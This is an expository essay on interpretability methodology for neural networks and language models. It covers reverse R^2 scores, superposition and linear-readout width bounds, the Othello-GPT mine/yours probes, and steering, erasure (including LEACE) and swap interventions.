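The pixel results also weaken the evidence from the cartoon scenes, where the pixels have a higher forward $R^2$ than the trained network and nearly the same reverse $R^2$. Relative to its ceiling, the reverse score is higher for the pixels, at 0.42 compared with 0.31 for the network. The pixel baseline has four times as many dimensions as DINOv3's vector, which especially helps the forward probe. Even so, much of the linear relation to position was already in the image, and a comparison with the untrained network alone would suggest that training created it.

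Dividing the explained variance by its ceiling sometimes changes which network ranks higher. On MPI3D, the ceiling is 0.35 for the trained network and 0.96 for the untrained one, so the trained network ranks higher after the division, at 53% of its ceiling compared with 42%. On dSprites, the ceilings are nearly equal, and the untrained network still scores much higher.

The result can also depend on how the researcher codes the variables. Kutluozen and colleagues normally code a cyclic variable, such as an angle, as a sine and a cosine, and leave out categories such as shape. When they instead coded every variable as a single number, DINOv3 went from scoring 0.56 below its untrained copy on 3D Shapes to scoring 0.08 above it. Across three codings, the sign of the difference changed for two of the six combinations of model and data set. A reverse score depends on the layer, the data, the list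 of variables and their coding, so it can't rank the models in general.

### Variables with a small share

A low reverse score is weak evidence that a network hasn't learned a variable. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two unrelated properties of a list of 32 bits. The easy property was the value of one bit, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The networks learned both perfectly, including on new inputs, and used a linear readout for each. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

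The 5% of variance that the hard property explained was enough to control the network's output. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer for the hard property on every input, without changing its answer for the easy one, by adding or subtracting the difference between the average activations for the hard property's two values. This took a smaller change than for the easy property because the two averages were closer together.

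Properties that the network learned earlier, or that were true more often, tended to explain more variance. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the remaining gap came from intermediate results, since a network can compute a parity in several ways that leave different patterns in the activations. A regression on the parity alone leaves the variance from these patterns unexplained.

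The share of variance that a variable explains depends on the data set, even when the network stays the same. A yes-or-no variable that is true with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a balanced variable and about 0.01 for one that is true in 1% of cases. Suppose the variable adds a vector of squared length 10, and everything else in the layer has a total variance of 10. The variable then explains 20% of the variance in a balanced sample and 1% in a sample where it is true in 1% of cases, although it adds the same vector in both. Superposition lowers these shares further because many variables contribute to the layer's variance.

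*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured how much of the activations' variance at layer 25 lay along the directions of truth probes. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across nine tasks, with a mean of 7.5%, so some of these probes read very little of the variance. The share isn't quite a reverse score, because variation along a probe's direction can have causes other than truth.

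A single direction can also dominate the measure. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the first principal component holds up to 93% of the variance in the middle layers of Pythia-160M, compared with about 4 to 5% in untrained copies. Where it holds 93%, a variable unrelated to this component can explain at most 7% of the variance. A score of 0.05 then looks far below what is attainable, because the ceiling for a single variable is 0.93. After the model's final normalization step, the first component holds only 6%, so the share of variance that the same variable explains could change considerably from one side of a normalization step to the other.

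The high-variance directions also aren't necessarily the ones that matter most to the model. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, two directions hold 90% of the variance. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that removing the variation along them did not worsen the model's predictions on a sample passage. Adding small vectors along the eight highest-variance directions changed the model's output about a fifth as much as adding random vectors of the same length. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) kept only the eight highest-variance directions in GPT-2's middle blocks, which hold about 95% of the variance, and the model's predictions became nearly useless. Variance is less concentrated in some models. Pythia-70M's last layer needs 309 of its 512 directions to reach 90%. But in GPT-2, a variable may explain little of the variance only because it lies outside two directions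 that the model hardly uses.

### When a low score counts against linear encoding

A low reverse score means that the chosen variables explain little of the activations' variance. This is always evidence against the claim that those variables dominate the layer, as a linear world model requires, but it is evidence against a linear encoding of a variable only if the unexplained variance depends on that variable.

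The simulation meets this condition because its networks receive only the two variables and there is no noise, so the whole remainder must be a nonlinear function of them. The untrained network's score of 0.2 is therefore direct evidence that the variables do not have linear encodings in that network.

In the cartoon scenes, the remainder mixes the effects of other variables with nonlinear effects of position. The drawing program is deterministic and has 20 active variables in each style, so the activations for one style depend only on those 20 numbers. Twelve are positions, and the other eight are the directions the people face and their skin colors. If these eight explained most of the remainder, DINOv3 could have a perfect linear encoding of position and still score 0.18, but not if the remainder consisted mostly of squares and products of the positions. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge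 that their measures underrate sparse, low-variance and superposed variables, and that a variable with a faithful but curved encoding also scores low.

A researcher could separate these cases by first adding the remaining variables as predictors, then adding squares and products. Twenty variables have 210 squares and pairwise products, few enough to fit with 5,000 training scenes and check on the other 5,000. The researcher should then compare the variance explained by a variable's squares and products with the variance the variable explains linearly, not with the total variance. In the toy layer, the product of sentiment and language explains 36% as much variance as sentiment does linearly. In the layer where French adds (20, 20), the product explains none, although sentiment explains only 0.5% of the variance.

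## Linear encodings that a linear probe misses

A variable can have a perfect linear encoding and still be hard for a linear probe to read, because the layer may encode more variables than it has dimensions. As before, each feature adds a direction scaled by its value, the form that *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) also uses:

$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m = Az .$$

If the number of features $m$ exceeds the width $d$, their directions can't all be linearly independent. A readout for one feature then usually responds to some of the others, which is called interference.

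### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer of width 2 encodes three features along $a_1 = (1, 0)$, $a_2 = (0, 1)$ and $a_3 = (-1, -1)$. Each feature has a strength between 0 and 1, and at most two are active at once. The activations are then

$$h = (z_1 - z_3,\; z_2 - z_3).$$

An exact readout of feature 1 would have to give $a_1$ a score of 1 and the other two directions a score of 0. But the three directions add up to zero, so their scores must also add up to zero.

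A threshold doesn't solve the problem. If feature 1 has strength 0.6 and feature 2 has strength 1, the activation is (0.6, 1). If feature 3 replaces feature 2, the activation is (−0.4, −1). The midpoint of these two activations, (0.1, 0), is the activation for feature 1 alone at strength 0.1. A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so any linear readout that scores both strong cases above its threshold also scores this weak case above it.

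A nonlinear decoder recovers all three strengths exactly. Adding the same amount to every strength leaves the activations unchanged, so many combinations fit any given activation vector. Only one of them has no negative strengths and at least one zero:

$$z_3 = \max(0, -h_1, -h_2), \qquad z_1 = h_1 + z_3, \qquad z_2 = h_2 + z_3 .$$

For (−0.4, −1) this gives strengths of 0.6, 0 and 1, as it should.

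Linear probes lose only a little accuracy here. If the three pairs of features are equally common and the strengths are uniform, the readout $h_1 - h_2/2$ with a threshold of 0.25 is 92% accurate at telling whether feature 1 exceeds 0.5. The loss is much larger if the training data lack one of the pairs. If features 1 and 3 never occur together in training, the first coordinate alone, with a threshold of 0.5, is always right on the training data, because it equals $z_1$ for one remaining pair and $-z_3$ for the other. On the missing pair it equals $z_1 - z_3$, and the same probe detects only a quarter of the cases where feature 1 exceeds 0.5, even though feature 1 has the same direction as in training.

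### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that other work often treats as one. Linear representation means that $h = Az$ for every text. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a readout vector $b_i$ with

$$|b_i \cdot h - z_i| < \varepsilon$$

for every text in a stated set. Their set contains all texts with at most $k$ active features, whose values lie between −1 and 1.

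A readout must give its own feature's direction a score near 1 and every other feature's direction a score near 0. Its weights need not match the direction it reads, as in the earlier example of sentiment and French. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case by adding one large vector to every direction and a different large vector to every readout. The directions can then have cosines of about 0.9 with one another, while each readout has a cosine of about 0.1 with the direction it reads. A small cosine between a probe's weights and a proposed direction is therefore weak evidence that the feature isn't encoded along that direction, although Garg and colleagues' construction needs a much wider layer.

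How wide the layer must be depends on the decoder. If any decoder is allowed, classical results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a width of order $k\log(m/k)$ is enough. The decoder considers all combinations of features that would produce the observed activations and picks the one with the smallest total absolute strength. For linear readouts, Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order $k^2 \log m$ is enough and that one of order

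$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

is necessary. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width in both cases. But the width that linear readouts need grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once.

The table gives widths for a million features. The first two columns of widths use natural logarithms and set the unknown constants to 1, so they are only rough estimates. The last column comes from the explicit construction in Garg and colleagues' proof, with a permitted error of 0.5.

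| Features active at once | Any decoder | Linear readouts, necessary | Linear readouts, guaranteed to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 22,000 |
| 100 | 921 | 20,000 | 2.2 million |

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, use the case with 100 active features to argue that a typical width of 4,096 is ample for nonlinear recovery but far too small for linear recovery. The 20,000 figure is weakly supported, because the theorem requires the permitted error to exceed $\sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt m$, which is about 2.2 here, more than the whole range of a feature's values. With ten active features, the error only has to exceed 0.07, so the theorem does apply. The guarantee is also useless for 100 active features, because the 2.2 million dimensions it needs are more than enough to give every feature its own dimension.

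### Why the cost is nearly quadratic

To prove that the larger width is enough, Garg and colleagues choose directions with random entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt d$ and use each direction as its own readout. The chance that two directions have an inner product larger than $\mu$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so if $d$ exceeds $4\ln m/\mu^2$, some choice of directions keeps every inner product below $\mu$. The active features then cause an error of at most $k\mu$. Setting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ gives a width of $4k^2\ln m/\varepsilon^2$.

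The proof of the lower bound uses the matrix of all inner products $b_i \cdot a_j$, which has rank at most $d$ and diagonal entries close to 1. Suppose one readout has inner products larger than $\varepsilon/k$ in absolute value with $2k$ other features. At least $k of these inner products have the same sign, so a text with exactly $k$ of the corresponding features active produces an error above $\varepsilon$. Every row must therefore have fewer than $2k$ off-diagonal entries larger than $\varepsilon/k$ in absolute value.

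A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a matrix with a large diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank, so if $d$ is too small, every group of about $m/4k$ features contains a pair that interferes. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are enough interfering pairs to force $2k$ large entries into some row, which contradicts the limit on each row. The argument never assumes that a readout equals its feature's direction, so the bound also holds when they differ. For yes-or-no features, a similar argument gives a bound of the same order for readouts with a threshold, such as logistic regression.

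### One variable or all of them

These bounds assume that every readout must work on every allowed text, including the text where all the interfering features push in the same direction. A researcher usually probes one variable and reports average accuracy. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that average accuracy can behave differently from the worst case. According to *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026), a width proportional to $k$ is enough if the readouts only have to work with high probability.

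If a layer of width 4,096 encodes a million features in random directions, and 100 of them are active with value 1, the interference in any one readout has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{100/4096} \approx 0.16$. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations from the mean of each class, so a probe for a single feature would be 99.9% accurate. But if we read all million features this way, we would get about 700 false positives along with the 100 active features. Superposition therefore makes it hard to list everything a layer encodes even at levels of interference where a probe for a single feature still works well.

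Whether a linear probe misses a feature also depends on how success is measured. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls a feature's superposition linear if some linear decoder recovers the feature with an $R^2$ close to 1. In natural text, each of the million features would be active about once in 10,000 texts. The best linear readout would have an average $R^2$ of about 0.004, because the million features share 4,096 dimensions. But each feature would be easy to detect on a data set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

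The calculation assumes that the other features are active independently, so most of their interference cancels. Interference from features that occur together may not cancel. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose directions may be similar because the interference between them usually helps. A text about Christmas in July would lack that help.

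### Probes and sparse autoencoders on new combinations

In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested a probe on combinations of features that were absent from its training data. They drew the strengths of the active features uniformly between 0 and 1 and used a random matrix to compress them into fewer dimensions. The probe predicted whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5. Whenever feature 1 was active, all the other active features came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the test.

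With 100 features, ten of them active, and a width of 47, a linear probe was 68% accurate on the new combinations. Sparse coding did better. For each input separately, it searches for the strengths $z$ that minimize

$$\tfrac12\lVert h - Az\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i| ,$$

where the second term favors solutions with few active features. When it had to learn the directions from the activations as well, a classifier trained on its output reached 88%. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the true directions, accuracy stayed near 97% in simulations with up to 10,000 features. The new combinations were therefore recoverable, and the linear probe's errors don't show that feature 1 had lost its direction.

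Sparse autoencoders did no better than the linear probe, and most of them had learned the wrong directions. They estimate all the strengths in one pass through a fixed encoder, which might have adapted to the combinations in its training data. To test this, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the autoencoders' learned directions but replaced the encoder with the search for each input. This barely helped. The recovered strengths had an average correlation with the true ones of about 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 when sparse coding learned its own directions.

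They propose searching for a sparse solution for each input, using better directions. Finding those directions at large scale is still an open problem. Their method beat the linear probe with up to 500 features (92% against 83%) but fell behind it in larger simulations. With 5,000 features, the method's learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

In the simulations with 10,000 features, linear readouts recovered the full set very poorly, with an average correlation of 0.07. But the readout for feature 1 had an AUROC of about 0.93 on new combinations.

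In a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding had only a small advantage, averaging 95.8% across eight text-classification tasks, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. The tests used ordinary held-out examples because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from natural text. Linear probes therefore seem to miss little about these properties in familiar texts, but they may still fail on new combinations, as they do in the simulations.

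### Black and white, mine and yours

Linear probes can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable. In the Othello network, nonlinear probes could distinguish black pieces from white ones, but linear probes did poorly. When Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6% at the best layers.

The network predicts the moves of both players, so a piece that is "mine" at one move is "yours" at the next. Let $m$ be 1 for my piece and −1 for yours, and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The color of the piece is then $c = mt$, the XOR of the other two. If $m$ and $t$ each add a fixed vector to the activations, and the four combinations of their values are equally common, the average activation is the same for black and white pieces. On occupied squares, a linear probe for color can't exceed the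 75% limit for XORs, and a readout fitted by least squares does no better than chance.

The probe's accuracy of 75% fits this account. A game starts with four pieces and each move adds one, so on average about 47% of the 64 squares are empty over a whole game. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of every piece would be right about 73% of the time, so nearly all of the 75% could come from telling empty squares from occupied ones.

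Nanda found the better labels after noticing neurons that were active on every other move. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes linear probes for color that were nearly perfect when trained only on odd moves or only on even moves. The two probes' weights were almost exact negatives of each other, so either probe worked fairly well on the other's moves once its output was reversed. Training one probe on all moves canceled the signal. Superposition does not explain this failure, because two directions for each of the 64 squares take up at most 128 of the layer's 512 dimensions.

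The case is also evidence against the strong claim, which Marks tested, that the XOR of any two linearly readable properties is also linearly readable. A linear probe can read whose piece it is almost perfectly, and it can probably read whose turn it is, since some attention heads attend only to one player's moves. But the XOR of these two properties is hard to read linearly.

The nonlinear probe that Li and colleagues trained could succeed even if the network represented the board linearly, because the probe could read $m$ and $t$ and multiply them. Nanda suspects that it did this. Some representations are curved, however. Lee and colleagues list spirals as the representation of the numbers in two-digit addition in three language models. Even with a curved representation, a linear probe's success depends on the variable it predicts. If a model spaces the days of the week evenly around a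 circle, a linear probe for the day's number from 1 to 7 has an $R^2$ of at most 0.66, but linear probes for the sine and cosine of the day's angle can be perfect.

### What a failed probe supports

A failed linear probe shows only that this fitting procedure, with this amount of data, did not find an accurate readout of this variable on these inputs. The layer may still contain the information, and a closely related variable may have its own direction. How strongly the failure counts against a linear encoding depends on how often probes miss encodings that exist. The earlier illustration started with even odds and a 0.05 chance of a miss, and a failure lowered the probability of an encoding to 0.20. If interference or a small training set raises the chance of a miss to 0.15, a failure lowers that probability only to 0.43.

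More training data and a weaker penalty can rule out a poor fit. Training separate probes under different conditions can reveal a badly chosen variable, as it did for odd and even moves. The difference between the class averages can also reveal a direction that no readout separates cleanly. In the layer with three features, if all pairs are equally common, subtracting the average activation for a weak or absent feature 1 from the average for a strong one gives (0.75, 0), which lies exactly along $a_1$ because the contributions of features 2 and 3 combine symmetrically. In larger layers, this comparison works if the other features are unrelated to the variable, since their contributions then average out. Under that condition, if the class averages coincide in a large sample, as the simple model predicts for black and white pieces, the variable has no linear encoding in that layer.

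## Whether the model uses the direction

A variable can pass every test so far and still have no effect on what the model does. The best defense of linear probes is that the rest of the network reads activations the same way a probe does. Apart from a rescaling step, every part of a transformer that takes in activations first applies a linear map. Attention heads multiply activations by weight matrices, and the output layer scores each token with a weighted sum of them. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h + b)$ has the same form as a probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$. The next layer could therefore use a linearly readable variable directly, but it would need further computation to use one that only a nonlinear probe can read. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes to more powerful ones.

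### The argument from linear interfaces

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture makes linear structure necessary. They assume that each layer adds its output to the activations, that the output matrix $W_U$ and the maps by which attention heads copy information are linear, and that all positions share the same weights. They call a feature $f$ "communicable" if several contexts $c$ share a value of it and some weights $\phi$ on the token scores recover it in every context:

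$$\phi^\top W_U\, h(c) = g(f(c)).$$

They prove that the part of the activations relevant to such a feature lies in a subspace that doesn't depend on the context. In the proof, they set $w = W_U^\top \phi$, which makes the left-hand side $w \cdot h(c)$. Two contexts with the same feature value then have the same score, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$.

The definition already contains the linear readout that the theorem is meant to explain. $\phi$ need not match any learned weights. Because a language model has many more tokens than dimensions, $W_U^\top\phi$ can normally equal any vector, so a readout a researcher finds in an untrained network also qualifies. The theorem also applies to the toy layer with English and French reviews, where the first coordinate is 3 for a favorable review and 1 for an unfavorable one in both languages, yet sentiment has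 no fixed direction.

Saurez and colleagues tested their idea by training a small transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear output network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe for the answer reached only about 20%. In other training runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circular pattern, and the probe succeeded. The output layer evidently affects what is linearly readable just before it. But a linear output layer with 95% accuracy would already be a linear readout of the answer, so the experiment is little evidence about other variables or earlier layers. Saurez and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem may not cover features that act through attention's queries and keys, which the model multiplies together.

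Their other evidence is better. They derived a direction for each of five countries from the country's name alone, then used those directions to classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The best attention head in LLaMA3-8B was 83% accurate, which is too high to be luck even though it was selected from all the heads. The activations for the name and the description must have something in common, but this doesn't show that later layers use it.

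Let $F$ be some output of the model, such as the score of one token. Adding a small vector $v$ to the activations changes $F$ by about $g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient of $F$ with respect to the activations. If $v$ is the vector that the variable adds, a probe can detect the variable even when $g \cdot v = 0$, because $g$ depends on the model's learned weights and fitting a probe doesn't use them.

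### Properties that a task cannot use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One training set contained only past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help with the task. A comparison set of the same size had mixed tenses. On one recurrent network, probes for tense were 82.8% accurate after past-tense training and 82.9% accurate after mixed training (chance was 50%). In the equivalent comparison for whether the subject was singular or plural, the probes were 78.8% and 79.5% accurate.

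Most of this accuracy came from word vectors already trained on ordinary text. With randomly initialized word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the network compared the first letters of two strings, and they inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance.

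Their probes had a hidden layer, so the results concern decodability in general, not just linear decodability. The results also show only that the task doesn't require tense. Tense could still influence a network's answers, and testing whether it does requires an intervention.

### Adding a direction

The simplest intervention adds a vector to the activations while the model runs,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

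and then checks whether the output changes as the vector's label predicts. The usual control adds random vectors of the same length. A result counts if the labeled behavior changes more than under nearly all of the random vectors, and if unrelated behavior changes little. Beating random vectors is easier than it sounds, because they are almost perpendicular to $g$. In a layer of width 2,304, a vector whose cosine with $g$ is only 0.1 already has nearly five times the typical effect.

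The choice of vector matters because adding a probe's weights to the activations can change more than the probed feature. In the earlier linear layer, a favorable review adds $v = (2,0)$, French adds $u = (1,1)$, and the sentiment probe has weights $(1,-1)$, which equal $v - u$. Adding these weights to the activations of an unfavorable French review therefore changes both the sentiment and the language, producing the activations of a favorable English review.

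Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of vectors between the two extremes,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu ,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance within the classes. A small $\lambda$ gives a probe that corrects for noise, and a very large one gives $\Delta\mu$ itself. To keep any vector from winning merely by disturbing the model more, they compared steering effects at an equal side effect, which they measured as the change in next-token predictions on neutral sentences.

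In three models from different families, the vectors that best steered truthfulness and sentiment lay closer to $\Delta\mu$ than the best probes did. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. An intermediate vector steered sentiment 27 to 56% more strongly than $\Delta\mu$, but the advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and steering texts matched. A researcher who steers with a probe's weights and sees little effect may therefore have tested the wrong vector.

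*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap in Gemma 2-2B-it. The researchers asked the model 50 questions about invented places, treaties and other things, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two sets perfectly, including on questions left out of its training. Yet adding the difference between the two sets' average activations to the model's activations made it refuse less often and fabricate more. That difference may reflect surface properties of invented names as well as any information about whether a name is unfamiliar. The norm of the name's input vector was enough to classify the questions with 83% accuracy.

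Galeone and colleagues found that one vector could both distinguish two of a model's output formats and change its output. They made the vector by subtracting the output weights for the marker that opens a code block from those for an opening brace. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the code block from every answer, which none of 100 random vectors did. But a vector made this way raises one token's score relative to the other's almost by construction, so its success is little evidence of what determines the model's output format.

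They also treat a cosine of 0.12 between a hand-built detection vector and a refusal vector as meaningful. That is about six times the typical value for random vectors, and the cosine ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. But much of the similarity probably comes from how the vectors were built. Each is the average of the output weights for some words minus the average for others. Both add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" has opposite signs in the two. If the weights for different words were unrelated and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

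*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes a similar gap for errors by medical models, and cites tool-using agents that fail to act even though a probe reaches 99% AUROC. But if adding a direction doesn't have the intended effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the variable. In superposition, adding one feature's direction also disturbs other features, which can hide that effect.

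### Removing a subspace

Erasure asks whether the model does worse without the variable. The obvious method subtracts whatever lies along the probe's weights:

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w .$$

Removing the probe's direction often leaves the variable readable. In the linear layer above, removing $(1,-1)$ leaves every review on a line along $(1,1)$. If the four kinds of review are equally common, a new probe can still detect sentiment with 75% accuracy. Removing $(1,1)$ as well deletes everything, including the review's language.

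Iterative nullspace projection applies this procedure to many dimensions. It trains a probe, removes the probe's directions, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT and measured how well the model could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The words were visible in BERT's input, and the model predicted 94% of them correctly before any directions were removed.

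| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% achieved by always guessing the more common class, but erasing this information did not harm the model's performance. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, though six is a very small sample. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from the model, erasing information about phrase ends lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The model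 may therefore make some use of phrase ends when it has to guess a word from its context.

The large effects in the table are less certain. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and needed 765 projections to erase fine-grained part-of-speech information from a 768-dimensional layer. Word accuracy fell to 14.6%, but removing random directions lowered it further, to 4.9%, so the drop is not evidence that the model uses the part-of-speech directions.

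They got a cleaner result with LEACE, an eraser that *LEACE* introduced. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same average activation. It then finds the smallest change, in mean square, that makes the averages equal. For a yes-or-no variable the formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot\Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu, \qquad w = \Sigma^{+}\Delta\mu ,$$

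where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma^{+}$ the pseudoinverse of the covariance. LEACE reads the variable with a probe's weights but subtracts along the difference between the averages. In the linear layer it removes exactly what sentiment adds and leaves the language alone.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used LEACE to remove only 45 directions for fine-grained parts of speech. Word accuracy fell to 71.0%, compared with 94.0% when random directions were removed. For coarse parts of speech it fell to 90.2%, a loss of 4 points, whereas Elazar and colleagues had found a loss of 32 with an older method. BERT seems to use parts of speech, but much less than the older method suggested. In *LEACE*'s own experiments on BERT, erasure did the most damage in layer 11, although probes for part of speech work best in earlier layers.

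Activations can still carry information about a variable when their averages are the same for each class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score with equal class averages can still have an AUROC above chance. For example, if one class always scores 0 and the other scores −2 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, both average 0, but the AUROC is 0.67. If black and white pieces in the Othello network have the same average activation, as the simple model predicts, LEACE changes nothing, although a nonlinear probe can tell the colors apart.

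*LEACE* describes erasing part of speech from every layer of several language models. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. But a few random directions in a wide layer hold very little of the variance, so erasing an unrelated property of similar variance would be a fairer control. In Pythia-12B, erasure raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 that word frequencies alone would give. A model that had lost all information about the context could still predict from those frequencies, so missing information can't fully explain the increase. Erasure must also have produced activations that the later layers handle badly.

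### How reliable the edits are

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used separately trained probes to check the edits. Completeness measures how fully an edit changes the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changes another property. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. The target property was whether BERT represents a subject as singular or plural, in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the model has to supply the verb.

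| Edit in the last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Linear flip to the other value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Best nonlinear flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The linear flip uses the same probes as the projection, but moves the activations to the other side of the probes' decision boundaries. In most settings, it reduced the model's accuracy on the verb from 98.6% to almost zero. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scores badly because no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so such activations never occurred in training for either BERT or the checking probes. In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear flips were more reliable than the linear one, so results about linear edits in the last layer may not hold in the middle of a network.

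*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a newer method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. That score comes from a probe, so it shows only that another classifier detects the new value. Testing whether later layers respond to the value requires checking the model's own output.

### Swapping one component, and dormant pathways

A swap takes the variable's value from a real input instead of inventing one. The researcher runs the model on a base input and a source input, then replaces the base's component along a unit vector $v$ with the source's:

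$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v\cdot(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\,v .$$

If $v$ carries sentiment, replacing the component along $v$ in the activation for a favorable English review with that from an unfavorable French review should produce the output for an unfavorable English review. Swapping this component between reviews with the same sentiment should change nothing. For the random control, the change needs to be rescaled to the same length as the change along $v$, since a random direction captures very little of the difference between two inputs.

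A swap can succeed even when the model never uses the variable. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is the variable, 1 or −1, and later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but later layers copy it to the output. Take $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, a base at $(-1,0)$ and a source at $(1,0)$. The swap produces $(0,1)$, which changes the output from 0 to 1. This happens because $v$ has a component along both coordinates, so swapping along it turns part of the difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second.

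According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues constructed a case of this kind, and Wu and colleagues disputed how often such cases arise in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. Its synthetic examples include hidden pathways that produce the expected behavior and changes in behavior that don't appear during the test. Some departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers, so distance from natural activations alone can't show whether a departure is harmful.

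In the example, swapping the whole activation vector shows that the partial swap was misleading. The full swap gives $(1,0)$, a natural state, and the output stays at 0. LEACE shows the same thing, because it removes only the first coordinate and also leaves the output unchanged. If a partial swap changes the output but the full swap doesn't, the likely reason is a dormant pathway.

A swap can also work through the model's normal pathway without showing that the encoding is linear. Suppose later layers read sentiment from the toy layer's first coordinate. Replacing the first coordinate of an unfavorable French review, (1, 4), with that of a favorable English one, (3, 1), gives (3, 4), which the model classifies as favorable. But a real favorable French review is at (3, 7). The model uses a linear readout of sentiment here, even though sentiment has no fixed direction.

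### Function vectors that decoders miss

Steering can also succeed where decoding fails. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Nadaf made each vector by averaging the last token's activations over 15 prompts with worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without examples. The study tested 12 tasks on each of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

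For each combination, Nadaf added the vector to prompts without examples and recorded the accuracy for the best layer and strength. Nadaf also applied the model's output layer to the unsteered activations at every layer (the logit lens) and checked whether the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. With a threshold of 10% for both measures, 58 combinations were both steerable and decodable, three were only decodable, and ten were only steerable. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the logit lens found the answer in at most 5.6% of cases.

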